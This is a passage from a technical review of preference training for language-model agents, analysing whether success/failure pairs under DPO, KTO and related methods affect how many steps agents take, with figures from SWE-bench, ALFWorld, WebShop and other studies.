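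These results concern reasoning text under PPO and GRPO, and only part of the argument applies to preference pairs. DPO in its usual form does not divide by length, so the 1/T effect is absent. The point about the last token still applies, because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected text's end marker along with the rest of its tokens. DPO also raises the probability of the chosen text's end marker, which offsets the decrease to the extent that the model treats the two endings alike. In KTO, an undesirable example has no paired chosen text to provide this offset. For an agent, an end marker closes each turn, so lowering its probability would lengthen the reasoning before an action. The argument does not extend to the number of actions when a simulator ends the episode at the goal or at a step limit, because a trajectory that reaches the limit contains no decision to stop that training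 could discourage.

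## Whether failed attempts are longer than successful ones

DPO can learn from the number of steps in preference pairs, among other features. If failed attempts are usually longer than successful ones, pairs labeled only by outcome could teach a model to take fewer steps, even though nobody marked any step as needless; if failed attempts are usually shorter, they could teach it to take more. Records of real agents show both patterns, depending on which attempts one compares.

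### Two comparisons with opposite answers

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. An agent reads a bug report, explores and edits the code, and submits a patch, which succeeds if it passes the task's tests. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two subsets of these tasks and found longer failures in all six cases. The gap ranged from 12.6% for an agent called SWE-agent to 82.5% for one called OpenHands, which averaged 54 steps in its successes and 99 in its failures. (The paper counts a thought, an action and its result as three separate steps.)

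These averages mix easy and hard tasks. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, which may also take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. *Beyond Resolution Rates* addresses this with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that each attempted the same 500 tasks once. An agent here is a language model plus a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The data cover 14 models and 8 frameworks.

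The study first compares each agent's failed attempts with its own successful ones. All 19 agents took more steps on average when they failed, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. The study also reports Cliff's δ, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is longer than a randomly chosen success, minus the probability that it is shorter. It ranged from 0.173 to 0.567, so, ignoring ties, the failure is longer in 59% to 78% of such random pairs. The two measures can rank agents differently, because a few very long failures can raise an average a lot without making most failures long. Claude 3 Opus's failures were on average only 20.4% longer than its successes, but its δ was 0.506, while CodeSweep's failures were 89.2% longer and its δ was 0.383.

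The second comparison is between successful and failed attempts at the same task. It excludes the 55 tasks that no agent solved and the 29 that every agent solved, which leaves 416. On those 416, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6, so failures were 10% shorter. Successes were longer on 263 of the tasks, or 63%.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the outcome. Comparing a single agent's attempts across tasks leaves differences in difficulty, and all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. Comparing different agents on the same task leaves differences in ability, because the successes come mostly from stronger agents, which may work more thoroughly. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). Claude 3 Opus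 started editing immediately on every task and solved 15.1% of them.

Both patterns can appear even if whether an attempt succeeds has no connection with its length. Suppose, for example, that two agents attempt two tasks many times, and the number of steps depends only on the agent and the task.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 30 steps, succeeds 90% of the time | 60 steps, succeeds 50% of the time |
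| Hasty agent | 20 steps, succeeds 50% of the time | 40 steps, succeeds 10% of the time |

Successes and failures have exactly the same length if we compare attempts by one agent at one task. They differ if we combine tasks or agents. Across both tasks, the careful agent's failures average 55.0 steps and its successes 40.7, because most of its failures are on the hard task, which takes more steps. The hasty agent's failures average 32.9 steps and its successes 23.3. But across both agents, successes on the easy task average 26.4 steps and failures 21.7, because most of the successes come from the careful agent, which takes more steps. On the hard task, successes average 56.7 steps and failures 47.1.

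In real data too, much of the difference between successes and failures on the same task is explained by which model made the attempt. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) tested ways of guessing which of two attempts at the same SWE-bench task had failed, using one attempt per task from each of seven models. Picking the attempt by the model with the higher overall failure rate was right for 72% of the pairs. Adding the length of each attempt's record after 20 steps lowered this to 65%.

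### Repeated attempts by one model at one task

Developers often build preference pairs in a third way. They sample several attempts at each task from the model they are training, then pair a success with a failure, so the agent and the task are the same for both. We can't infer from the two comparisons above whether the success or the failure will be longer.

A failed attempt can be paired with a successful one at the same task only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at that task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) draws on several collections of repeated attempts. In one, a Qwen coding model made 67,074 attempts at 6,306 software tasks, and 27.6% of the tasks had mixed outcomes. In two others, with ten attempts per task, 40.6% and 34.8% of the tasks did. More attempts per task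 make more tasks usable, because r independent attempts, each with probability q of success, include both outcomes with probability 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. If the model solves a task one time in ten, the chance of getting a usable pair is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also examined how early failed attempts can be told apart from successful ones. When both attempts came from the same model on the same task, early monitors ranked the failed one as more likely to fail in only 50% to 55% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The signal was stronger later in the attempt and for weaker agents. This suggests that any difference in length arises mainly late, when one attempt finishes and the other continues or gives up.

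The length gap between failed and successful attempts depends partly on the action limit that the developer chose. In ALFWorld, no success can be longer than a failure that runs to the 50-action limit. *DetourBench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with known shortest solutions, found that 95 of 99 failures had reached the action limit. Doubling the limit would double the length of every attempt stuck in a loop, without any change in the agent's behaviour. A limit also turns some long attempts into failures, since an agent that would have finished on step 55 fails if the limit is 50.

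If the agent itself decides when to stop, failures can be short. A coding agent can submit a wrong patch without testing it, and a shopping agent can buy the first item it finds. This may be why Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues saw no large length gap on WebShop, where a purchase ends the episode.

### Lengths by outcome during training

Several papers report how long individual models' failed and successful attempts were, but they combine results from different tasks. In *ReCast* (2026), for example, failed trajectories averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2, and failures were longer for each of the three main models.

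*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gives such figures for a model with 9 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to fix software bugs. One run was plain, and in two others a stronger model supplied hints. One kind of hint named the file and stated the edit to make, while the other only explained the principle of the repair. The table shows the average number of tokens per attempt during training and the average score on three tests without hints. The training success rates can be calculated from the three token averages in each row.

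| Training | Tokens in successes | Tokens in failures | Tokens in all attempts | Training success rate (computed) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 24,592 | 34,988 | 32,212 | 27% | 35.3% |
| Hints that state the edit | 14,864 | 22,139 | 19,082 | 42% | 32.7% |
| Hints that explain the principle | 20,828 | 31,316 | 27,535 | 36% | 38.3% |

Failures used between 42% and 50% more tokens than successes. These averages mix easy and hard tasks. They also cover the whole of training, so the successes and failures may come from different stages of the model's training.

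The run with the shortest trajectories produced the worst model. Hints during training let the model skip finding the relevant code and working out the change, but in the evaluation it had to do both without them. The paper warns that shorter training trajectories are not, on their own, evidence of better learning. Each run was done only once, so the exact differences may not repeat, but the warning doesn't depend on them. A model can also drop useful steps without hints. In the plain run, the agent ran tests an average of 2.87 times per attempt at the start of the first pass through the tasks, but only 1.58 times at the start of the second.

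Written mathematics answers show a similar gap. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, reports the average length of answers to 100 school-level word problems. After ordinary GRPO training, correct answers averaged 212 tokens and incorrect ones 295. Early in training, the averages were 212 and 281, so only the incorrect answers had grown longer. This fits Fatemi and colleagues' argument that negative signals can lengthen output. However, the paper's two GRPO-trained models answered 81% and 89% of the full test correctly, so 100 problems would yield only about 10 to 20 incorrect answers. The incorrect answers at the two stages may also come from different problems, and harder problems may need longer answers.

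### Which way the length signal points

For KTO, a developer can label one model's attempts at many tasks as desirable or undesirable, depending on whether they succeeded. The undesirable examples will then tend to be longer, partly because they come from harder tasks. A model that learns from such data to avoid length could stop too early on the tasks that need the most steps.

Song and colleagues instead pair an expert's success with the model's own failure on the same task, so the two trajectories come from different agents. If the pairs differed in length by the average found in the task-matched comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the chosen trajectory would be 4.4 steps longer than the rejected one. DPO could then lower its loss by making the model take more steps, which might be useful if the extra steps are tests or careful reading. In ALFWorld, where failures often run to the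 step limit, pairs built the same way would favour short trajectories.

When the same model produces both attempts, whether the failed one is longer depends on the environment and the step limit. A developer can check this before training by averaging the difference in steps between the chosen and rejected attempts. A few attempts that hit the limit can skew the average, so it is worth also checking the share of pairs in which the rejected attempt is longer.

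Failed attempts also differ from successful ones in what the agent does. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install research software, found that overall length was a weak sign of success, but that failed runs spent less time inspecting the system and more time repeating installation and build attempts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) compared different models on the same tasks and found that long streaks of repeated commands were associated with lower scores. Outcome-only pairs can therefore teach a model something about avoiding failed retries, which are one kind of redundant action, but much less about avoiding waste that is just as common in successful attempts.

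### Waste in successful attempts

Successful attempts contain a good deal of waste. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that book car rides with software tools while talking to a simulated customer. They had people do the agent's job on each of the 58 tasks, with the same simulated customer, and used the median numbers of tool calls and messages these people needed as the task's reference floor. Anything above the floor counts as excess. A solution shorter than the floor may exist.

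Of 496 successful attempts by language models, only 10.3% had no excess of either kind. Another way to put it is that 71.2% used excess tool calls and 65.7% sent excess messages. These attempts were not a random sample, because Han and colleagues chose many of them to contrast in calls or messages, so the shares could be lower in ordinary use. Three of the successful attempts show what the excess looks like:

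- An agent booking a ride to a McDonald's made 25 tool calls, 18 above the floor. It searched for five wrong places before using the destination it had been given, and it also retried bookings.
- An agent arranging an airport pickup sent 7 excess messages. The customer told it twice to handle the matter, but it asked for the same address three times.
- An agent planning a trip with several stops made 4 excess calls and sent 6 excess messages. It asked for a flight number after the customer had told it to decide, then cancelled and rebooked the first leg.

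Each of these three attempts could be the chosen trajectory in a pair labeled only by outcome. Han and colleagues propose a score that starts at 1 for a success and is multiplied by 0.884 for each excess tool call and by 0.783 for each excess message. They fitted these two multipliers to people's judgments of which of two successful attempts was more efficient. By this formula, the three attempts score about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.14.

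The score worked well for messages but not for tool calls. On new tasks, it agreed with people's judgments in 90.6% of pairs that differed in messages, but in only half of the 22 pairs that differed in tool calls alone. People preferred the attempt with more calls in 11 of those pairs. Their choices were not random, since two annotators agreed on 78.3% of pairs in a similar set.

In the 11 cases where the score and the human judgment differed, the extra calls were mostly useful checks. One agent planning a sightseeing trip made 28 calls to another's 20, but 18 of them checked travel times before it chose a route. Another agent made 10 calls instead of 5 because it reapplied the customer's request for a male, non-smoking driver after the time changed, while the shorter attempt dropped that request. A developer who ranked successful attempts by fewest calls would have rejected the better one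 in both cases.

Other kinds of agent show waste in successful attempts too. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found a detour or a loop in 51.2% of 1,294 successful attempts by agents that operate graphical interfaces. Not all waste involves repetition. In *DetourBench*, five models solved one task on every attempt but averaged between 17.0 and 21.7 actions, when 15 would have been enough. Neither the best nor the worst of the five made any repeated or invalid calls, so learning only to avoid repetition would not have shortened their attempts.

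Usually nobody knows the shortest solution, so wasted steps are hard to measure. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, get around this by running each task twice, the second time with a change that should not make it easier. They tested four navigation systems that use camera images to search for objects in simulated houses. They changed the task by sending the agent towards a different object for the first part of its route, replacing one action with an unrelated one, narrowing the camera's view, or altering the lighting or materials. If the agent succeeds both times but takes fewer steps after the change, its original route was longer than necessary. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it had to pursue an intermediate goal first.

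On average, 31.9% of the tests exposed a longer route than necessary. Some of these routes may have been reasonable choices given what the agent knew, as with the three empty drawers in the apple task. An agent searching an unfamiliar house may find the object sooner after a change because it happens to turn the right way. If the changes only reshuffled the search at random, the second run would still be shorter almost half the time.

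## Experiments that pair successes with failures

Pairs labeled only by outcome don't identify the unnecessary steps in successful attempts, so any efficiency an agent gains from them is a by-product. Some researchers report such gains, but most experiments with these pairs measured success rates and did not count steps.

### Expert successes and the agent's own failures

In exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), Song and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate expert trajectories. The trained agent then attempted each training task once, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the expert's trajectory wherever its own had earned a lower reward. The rejected trajectory need not be a complete failure, because WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit.

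They compared ETO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which adds the agent's own successes, but not its failures, to the expert data and repeats the imitation training. The table shows average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Imitation | RFT | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
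| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

In ALFWorld the score is the success rate, so ETO solved 96 of 140 familiar tasks, compared with 84 for imitation, and 97 of 134 new ones, compared with 90. The largest gain in score, 12 points, was on new variations in ScienceWorld. But the share of those tasks that the agent completed rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%, so much of the gain was probably partial credit.

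Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, later ran ETO on two Qwen models, three times each. On ALFWorld, ETO beat imitation by 4.2 to 8.5 points. On WebShop, its average reward matched imitation's for the smaller model and was 1.2 points higher for the larger one. ETO's advantage over imitation therefore seems solid on ALFWorld but less so on WebShop.

On WebShop and ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues' agent improved for two rounds of exploration and training but later declined. On ALFWorld, a second round left it worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits because every round uses the same expert trajectories.

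### Does ETO make plans shorter?

Song and colleagues also concluded that ETO makes agents more efficient. ScienceWorld awards points for each subgoal an agent completes, so they plotted score against number of steps for individual tasks. The ETO agent reached higher scores in fewer steps than the imitation agent. In tasks 15-90 and 19-23, it reached 100 points before the reference solution did. Song and colleagues did not report the average number of steps, either for successful attempts or for all attempts.

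An agent's score can rise faster even if its plans are no shorter. Suppose the imitation agent and the ETO agent both earn 50 points with the same six actions. The imitation agent then picks the wrong object and stays at 50, while the ETO agent picks the right one and reaches 100 at step 12. The ETO agent's curve is higher from then on because it avoided one mistake, but the imitation agent may also take 12 steps when it succeeds.

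The two tasks in which the ETO agent outperformed the reference solution are better evidence, since both attempts succeeded and the agent's was shorter. But two hand-picked tasks can't show that the agent's solutions are shorter on average.

In two other examples from the paper, the failed attempt takes fewer steps. Asked to find an animal, the imitation agent looks around the living room twice, selects a finger painting and fails after three actions. The ETO agent avoids the redundant second look, goes outside, finds a frog egg and succeeds after seven. On WebShop, the imitation agent buys a hair treatment in three actions without choosing the required option, while the ETO agent chooses that option and finishes in four. If the training pairs resembled these examples, the difference in length alone would have pushed the agent towards more steps.

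### Comparing parts of an attempt

Two other methods from 2024 tried to improve on ETO. Shi and colleagues' DMPO changed the loss, using the penalty and length normalisation described earlier, while IPR built its pairs differently. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the agent takes over at each step of an expert trajectory, chooses its own action and finishes the task. The agent's actions from that step on are the negative example, and the expert's remaining actions are the preferred one. IPR estimates the value of each decision by having the agent continue from it several times.

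Song and colleagues had tried a simpler version with one continuation per step. With ETO's usual settings, the average reward on WebShop fell to 8.3. Lowering the learning rate and constraining the model to stay closer to the reference model brought it back to 62.8, slightly below imitation. They suspect that the labels were inaccurate, which is plausible because a good action looks bad if the agent makes a mistake later.

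IPR's repeated continuations avoid this collapse, but they require many more model calls than ETO. To build the ALFWorld data for a small model, Gao and colleagues needed about 750,000 calls for IPR and 30,000 for ETO. Averaged over all their tests, the larger model scored 63.8 with IPR and 63.5 with ETO.

Their own method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), trains on whole-trajectory and step-level pairs and adds pairs of intermediate length. It divides an expert trajectory into groups of actions, such as going to the sink and cleaning the apple. In the most successful version, a strong language model chooses the group boundaries. For each group, the imitation agent starts from the same situation and takes the same number of actions, and its sequence becomes the negative example. The larger model's average score rose to 67.3, and its success rate on new ALFWorld tasks rose to 84.1%,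 from 77.9% with ETO. Removing the group pairs lowered performance more than removing either of the other kinds.

Both groups have the same number of actions, so the agent can't tell them apart by length. This could help it learn to recognize wasted actions. If the expert's group is "clean apple 1, go to the fridge" and the agent's is "clean apple 1, clean apple 1", the needless second wash is ranked below a useful move.

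However, HPL estimates the value of each group by having the agent continue from the end of the group five times and averaging the final rewards. An agent with plenty of steps left will probably succeed after one wash or two, so both groups get nearly the same value. Gao and colleagues use these values to filter the pairs and to postpone those with a small gap between the two values. A pair whose groups differ only by a harmless wasted step would therefore enter training late or not at all.

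They report rewards and success rates but no step counts. Counting steps over all attempts, including failures, could have been misleading, as one of their examples shows. The task is to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The IPR agent finds a mug, puts it away without cooling it, decides that it has finished and issues useless commands until its steps run out. The HPL agent takes the same mug from the same cabinet, cools it and succeeds. Correcting that one mistake saves many steps, even though the HPL agent also searched several wrong places before it found the mug.

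### Failures that nearly succeed

An agent's ordinary failures may be too poor to teach it much. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (*Co-Evolving Agents*, 2025) therefore trained a second agent to produce better failures. This "failure agent" learns by DPO to prefer the higher-reward trajectory in each pair of failed ones. The main agent then learns to prefer the expert's trajectory to failures from both agents, and better failures to worse ones.

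On ScienceWorld, 14.1% of the failure agent's attempts failed but earned a reward above 0.6, compared with 5.4% under ETO. The difference was smaller on WebShop, where the shares were 25.0% and 22.7%.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the new method earned an average reward of 66.7 on WebShop, against 63.0 for ETO, and 62.0 on new ScienceWorld variations, against 55.5. But those ETO scores come from Jung and colleagues' own runs. Song and colleagues had reported 67.4 and 65.0 for ETO with the same model, both higher than the new method's scores. Jung and colleagues also started from weaker imitation agents, which scored 59.2 on WebShop, against 63.1 for Song and colleagues' agents. Near-successes helped in Jung and colleagues' setup, but they may partly have made up for the weaker starting agents.

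Some of these near-successes may not contain a mistake worth avoiding. The paper describes a trajectory from a database task that joins the right tables and retrieves the correct list of reviewers, but the environment marks it as a failure. Using it as a negative example makes the model less likely to produce a good solution.

The paper gives step counts only in its examples. Nine of them compare a near-success with an ordinary failure at the same task, and the near-success took more steps in five, the same number in three and fewer in one. When the task was to buy a washable curtain, the ordinary failure took four steps, while the near-success took eight because it compared products and checked size, washability and price. Pairing these two failures favours the longer one, but pairing the eight-step failure with a shorter expert trajectory would favour the shorter one. The net effect on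 length depends on the mix of pairs, which the paper doesn't break down by length.

### Branches from the same state

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, made the comparison more exact by restoring the environment to as many as five points along a successful trajectory by a 122-billion-parameter model. At each point, the model proposed up to three different actions and played each one through to the end. An action was a negative example if the model failed after taking it. The preferred and rejected actions at each point therefore had the same history.

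They used these branches to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. As a control, they sampled successes and failures separately and compared them at the first action where the two differed. The table shows success rates on BabyAI and on BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules.

| Training | BabyAI | BabaIsAI |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 90% |
| DPO, pairs from separate attempts | 76% | 78% |
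| DPO, branches from restored states | 84% | 94% |
| Direct diversity optimization (DDO), same branches | 92% | 99% |

DPO on pairs from separate attempts produced a worse agent than imitation alone. One likely reason is that the first difference between a success and a failure is often not what caused the failure. Of these pairs, 79.3% came from the first fifth of the trajectory, whereas more than half of the restored branches came from the second half, where an agent can make mistakes it could not make earlier.

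DDO differs from DPO in how it treats several successful actions at the same point. It is designed to keep all of them in use, with target shares proportional to the square roots of their shares under the reference model. Suppose the reference model's successful choices start a short route 80% of the time and a long route 20% of the time. The square roots have a 2:1 ratio, so the targets are about 67% and 33%, and the long route's share rises. If the reference model preferred the long route, the short route's share would rise instead, because the calculation doesn't include route length. With an exponent of 1 instead of the square root, the targets would keep the reference model's ratio, as the optimal policy does when only reaching the goal is rewarded.

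Ko and colleagues measured the variety of successful routes, not their length. In BabyAI, they removed turns that cancel each other before comparing routes, so an attempt with needless turning counted as the same strategy as one without it. They also took successful BabyAI attempts, replaced one action in each, and let the agent continue. DDO agents still reached the goal in 75.2% of cases and DPO agents in 69.7%. Such recovery is useful after a detour, but the test doesn't show how many extra steps it took.

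### The cost of labelling whole trajectories

In *TGPO*, a paper on web agents, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often outcome labels mark the same action in the same state as right in one attempt and wrong in another. They found such conflicts in 38.71% of their data for Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, and in 26.95% for C-WebShop, a set of 50 Chinese shopping tasks.

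To remove the conflicts, TGPO merges matching states from different attempts into a tree and labels each action by its place in the tree. The paper applies KTO to both the original labels and the tree's labels. It is the only paper discussed here that counts redundant steps, and its counts cover all attempts.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web: success | Steps | Redundant steps | C-WebShop: success | Steps | Redundant steps |
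|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 12.79 | 3.31 | 36.7% | 14.28 | 4.95 |
| Imitation | 31.8% | 11.73 | 2.76 | 70.3% | 9.73 | 1.26 |
| KTO, outcome labels | 27.1% | 11.94 | 2.90 | 72.9% | 9.42 | 1.40 |
| KTO, tree labels | 34.4% | 10.98 | 2.42 | 77.6% | 8.97 | 1.08 |
| DPO, tree labels | 34.0% | 11.53 | 2.88 | 72.1% | 9.85 | 1.41 |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 10.71 | 2.52 | 78.6% | 8.66 | 0.97 |

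Comparing the two KTO rows gives the best estimate of how much whole-trajectory labels lower the success rate, which is 7.3 percentage points on Online-Mind2Web and 4.7 on C-WebShop. With 50 tasks, 4.7 points is a difference of two or three tasks. The DPO run on C-WebShop already used labels from the tree, so the 6.5-point gap between it and TGPO does not measure the effect of whole-trajectory labels. The paper attributes that gap to TGPO's finer rewards and to the extra weight it gives to decisions where the available actions differ most in value.

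Imitation accounted for most of the drop in redundant steps on C-WebShop, cutting them from 4.95 to 1.26. Training the imitation agent further with DPO raised its success rate, but redundant steps increased slightly on both sets of tasks.

TGPO did produce plans with fewer steps than imitation, but its reward includes the number of steps. One term divides the length of the shortest known solution by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest still needed. In the apple task, an agent that goes to the fridge after the first wash scores 7/7 on this term, and one that washes the apple again scores 7/8. Another term subtracts 1 when the agent returns to an earlier state. TGPO's negatives therefore reflect more than whether the plan succeeded. The tree labels used for KTO may contain some of the same information, since the tree also identifies redundant actions.

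Even TGPO's lower counts of redundant steps may not mean that successful plans had fewer of them. On C-WebShop, TGPO raised success by 8.3 points over imitation and cut the average number of redundant steps by 0.29. If failures average about 3.5 more redundant steps than successes, the drop in failures would explain the entire cut. On Online-Mind2Web, a gap of about 3.6 steps would do the same.

### Whether failures teach more than extra successes

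ETO scored higher than RFT on all five of Song and colleagues' tests, which suggests that failures add something. In Gao and colleagues' repeated runs, the advantage was only 1.3 to 1.6 points on average. The two methods also use different successes. RFT adds successes on tasks the agent can already solve, while ETO's pairs contain expert solutions to tasks where the agent fell short. Some of ETO's gain could therefore come from further training on good solutions to harder tasks, regardless of what they are paired with. Training the agent again on the same expert solutions, without the failures, would separate the two effects.

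Training the agent on more of its own successes does not seem to close the gap. Jung and colleagues allowed RFT up to ten attempts per task, with more attempts at the difficult ones, and its WebShop score rose from 60.9 to 61.9. When they replaced their failure agent with a second agent trained with ordinary ETO, the score was 62.8 instead of 66.7, so the gain from near-successes did not come merely from having another agent.

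Failures are of little use to an agent that can't yet do the task. When Song and colleagues skipped imitation and trained Llama-2 only on pairs of its own attempts, its WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning it instead on its own successes, without expert examples (RFT), raised the score to 48.4, and then training on pairs of successes and failures (ETO) raised it to 51.2. Most of the gain came from the successes, and failures helped once the agent was reasonably competent.

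Ko and colleagues trained one agent only on the successful branches and another with DDO on all branches. Both started from a model that already succeeded on 86% of BabyAI and BabaIsAI tasks. After equal numbers of updates, the first agent succeeded on 64% and the second on 96%. This 32-point gap greatly overstates the benefit of negatives, because only 10 points are an improvement over the starting model. The rest of the gap exists because imitating the extra branches made the first agent worse. The large model may have succeeded in those branches after unusual actions from which the small one could not recover.

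Failures can also help without serving as negative examples. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), *Learning From Failure* (2024) marks trajectories with a prefix so that ordinary fine-tuning can include failed ones without presenting them as good examples. The 2026 paper also cites work by Tian and colleagues in which training directly on wrong reasoning improved results outside the training domain. A failed attempt usually contains many sound steps, and a model can learn from those too, so better results after adding failures don't prove that the model has learned what to avoid.

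Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two influences more cleanly. They trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, then chose the option with the largest difference in log-likelihood between the two copies. The original Mistral model got 60.0% of the test questions right. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 66.3%, and using both copies raised it to 81.2%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average. The method worked almost as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers.

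Hamdan and Yuret think that the model already had the scientific knowledge, since a few dozen wrong answers couldn't have supplied it, and that the negatives helped it tell right answers from plausible wrong ones. Training on correct answers had left the plausible wrong ones almost as likely as before. Wrong options from the same question worked best as negatives. But even unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" in answer to a chemistry question, brought accuracy to about 70%, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the particular errors in the negatives.

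These tests only required the model to choose among given answers, and the combined model can't easily generate text. This matters for planning because Razin and colleagues' model learned to recognise valid routes through a network without learning to produce any. Still, the advantage of near misses fits Jung and colleagues' results. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* takes the idea further by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

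If near misses also teach the most about efficiency, the best negative example would be a successful plan with one unnecessary step. Pairs labeled only by success or failure never use such a plan as the negative, because it succeeds.

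## Experiments that use deliberately padded or degraded plans as negatives

In *Growing Through Experience*, Zhang and colleagues created negative examples by deliberately adding needless steps to plans, but their experiments don't measure whether the trained models' plans became more compact.

### Where the padded plans come from

The plans come from running Monte Carlo tree search in VirtualHome, a simulated 3D household. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences by repeating four steps: it selects a promising point in the tree, adds an action not yet tried there, continues from that action in the simulator, and uses the resulting reward to update its value estimates for the actions along the way. The selection step gives rarely tried actions a bonus.

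The reward is +2 for satisfying a goal predicate and −0.1 for each timestep spent on an irrelevant action. Suppose the apple task has two predicates, that the apple is clean and that it is in the fridge. The short plan earns 4.0, the plan with a second wash and a walk back earns 3.8, and a plan that puts the apple away unwashed earns 2.0. Padding therefore lowers a plan's score in the search only slightly, since it takes 20 irrelevant steps to cancel out one predicate.

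The labels don't reflect this preference. An exploration is positive if it satisfied all the predicates and negative if it didn't, so the 4.0 plan and the 3.8 plan are both positive. Zhang and colleagues therefore create inefficient plans by adding unnecessary steps or repetitive actions, and label those negative too. They also call the additions "redundant verbal styles", so some of the padding may be extra words. That would teach something different, because a seven-action plan in long-winded sentences wastes tokens but no steps. Their description doesn't include how many padded plans they made, where in a plan they added the extra steps, or whether the padded plans still reached the goal.

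It isn't certain that the padded plans were part of the preference training. The paper later defines the pairs for its version of DPO, with states that achieve all goal predicates as positives and states in which goals remain unsatisfied as negatives. A padded plan that still gets a clean apple into the fridge would be a positive under this definition. Either the definition is incomplete or the pairs contained no working padded plans. Zhang and colleagues kept both passages in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025, and there seems to be no public code or data that would show which explanation is correct.

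### A loss that may neglect the padding

The loss in the paper also differs from ordinary DPO in a way that matters for padded plans. In the notation used earlier, it is

−log σ(β × [log π(e⁺) − log π(e⁻)]) + λ × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before preference training and λ sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weighting factor of 0.5. Here the reference model appears only in the penalty, so a pair's starting weight depends on how probable the two texts already are.

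Extra text usually makes a plan less probable. If padding adds 20 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the padded plan's log probability is 24 lower than the original's. With β = 0.1, the pair starts with a weight of about 0.08, a sixth of its weight in ordinary DPO. A failed plan that matches the successful one but lacks its last 20 such tokens would start with a weight of 0.92. If the code follows the printed formula, training concentrates on short failures and gives little weight to padded plans, which is the opposite of what a developer who wants compact plans would choose.

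### What overlap with a human plan can show

The paper evaluates plans mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's plan and a reference plan written by a person. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the model's plan, and recall is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

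The table applies this to the apple task, with whole actions in place of words and the seven-step plan as the human reference.

| Model's plan | Reaches the goal | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same seven steps | yes | 7/7 | 7/7 | 1.00 |
| Nine steps, with a second wash and a walk back | yes | 7/9 | 7/7 | 0.88 |
| The first six steps, so the apple never goes in the fridge | no | 6/6 | 6/7 | 0.92 |

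ROUGE-L falls when a plan contains extra steps, provided the score includes precision. But it falls less when a plan omits the step that matters most, so the failed plan scores higher than the wasteful one that works. The score also depends on who wrote the reference. If that person had washed the apple twice and walked back, the nine-step plan would score 1.00 and the efficient one 0.88. And since ROUGE-L normally compares words, "walk to the refrigerator" loses points if the reference has "go to the fridge", even though the action is the same. A higher score could therefore come from less padding, fewer omissions or wording closer to the human plans.

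The paper's other tests measure wasted steps even less directly. One asks the model to track an object's path and scores the answer by its longest common subsequence with the correct one, and six others consist of questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that their two largest models stayed accurate on long plans, while the baselines deteriorated beyond four steps. But that result is about tasks that need many steps, and a model could do well on them while still taking more steps than it needs.

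### The reported scores

Zhang and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate successful plans. They measured how this training had changed the model's probability for each token, applied the same changes to the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained the larger model to match the result. Preference training on successes and failures came last. They left their biggest model, with 405 billion parameters, untrained and shifted its output probabilities the way training had shifted those of the 70-billion-parameter model.

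The 405-billion-parameter model trained with the full method has a reported average of 62.71 on the five plan-generation tests, compared with 55.40 for GPT-4o. A 13-billion-parameter baseline with no preference training scored 59.99, only 2.7 points lower than the larger model. It was fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation, a method for preserving a model's existing abilities. The two models differ in too many ways for this gap to measure what the negatives contributed, but the baseline does show that a model can get most of the score without preference pairs.

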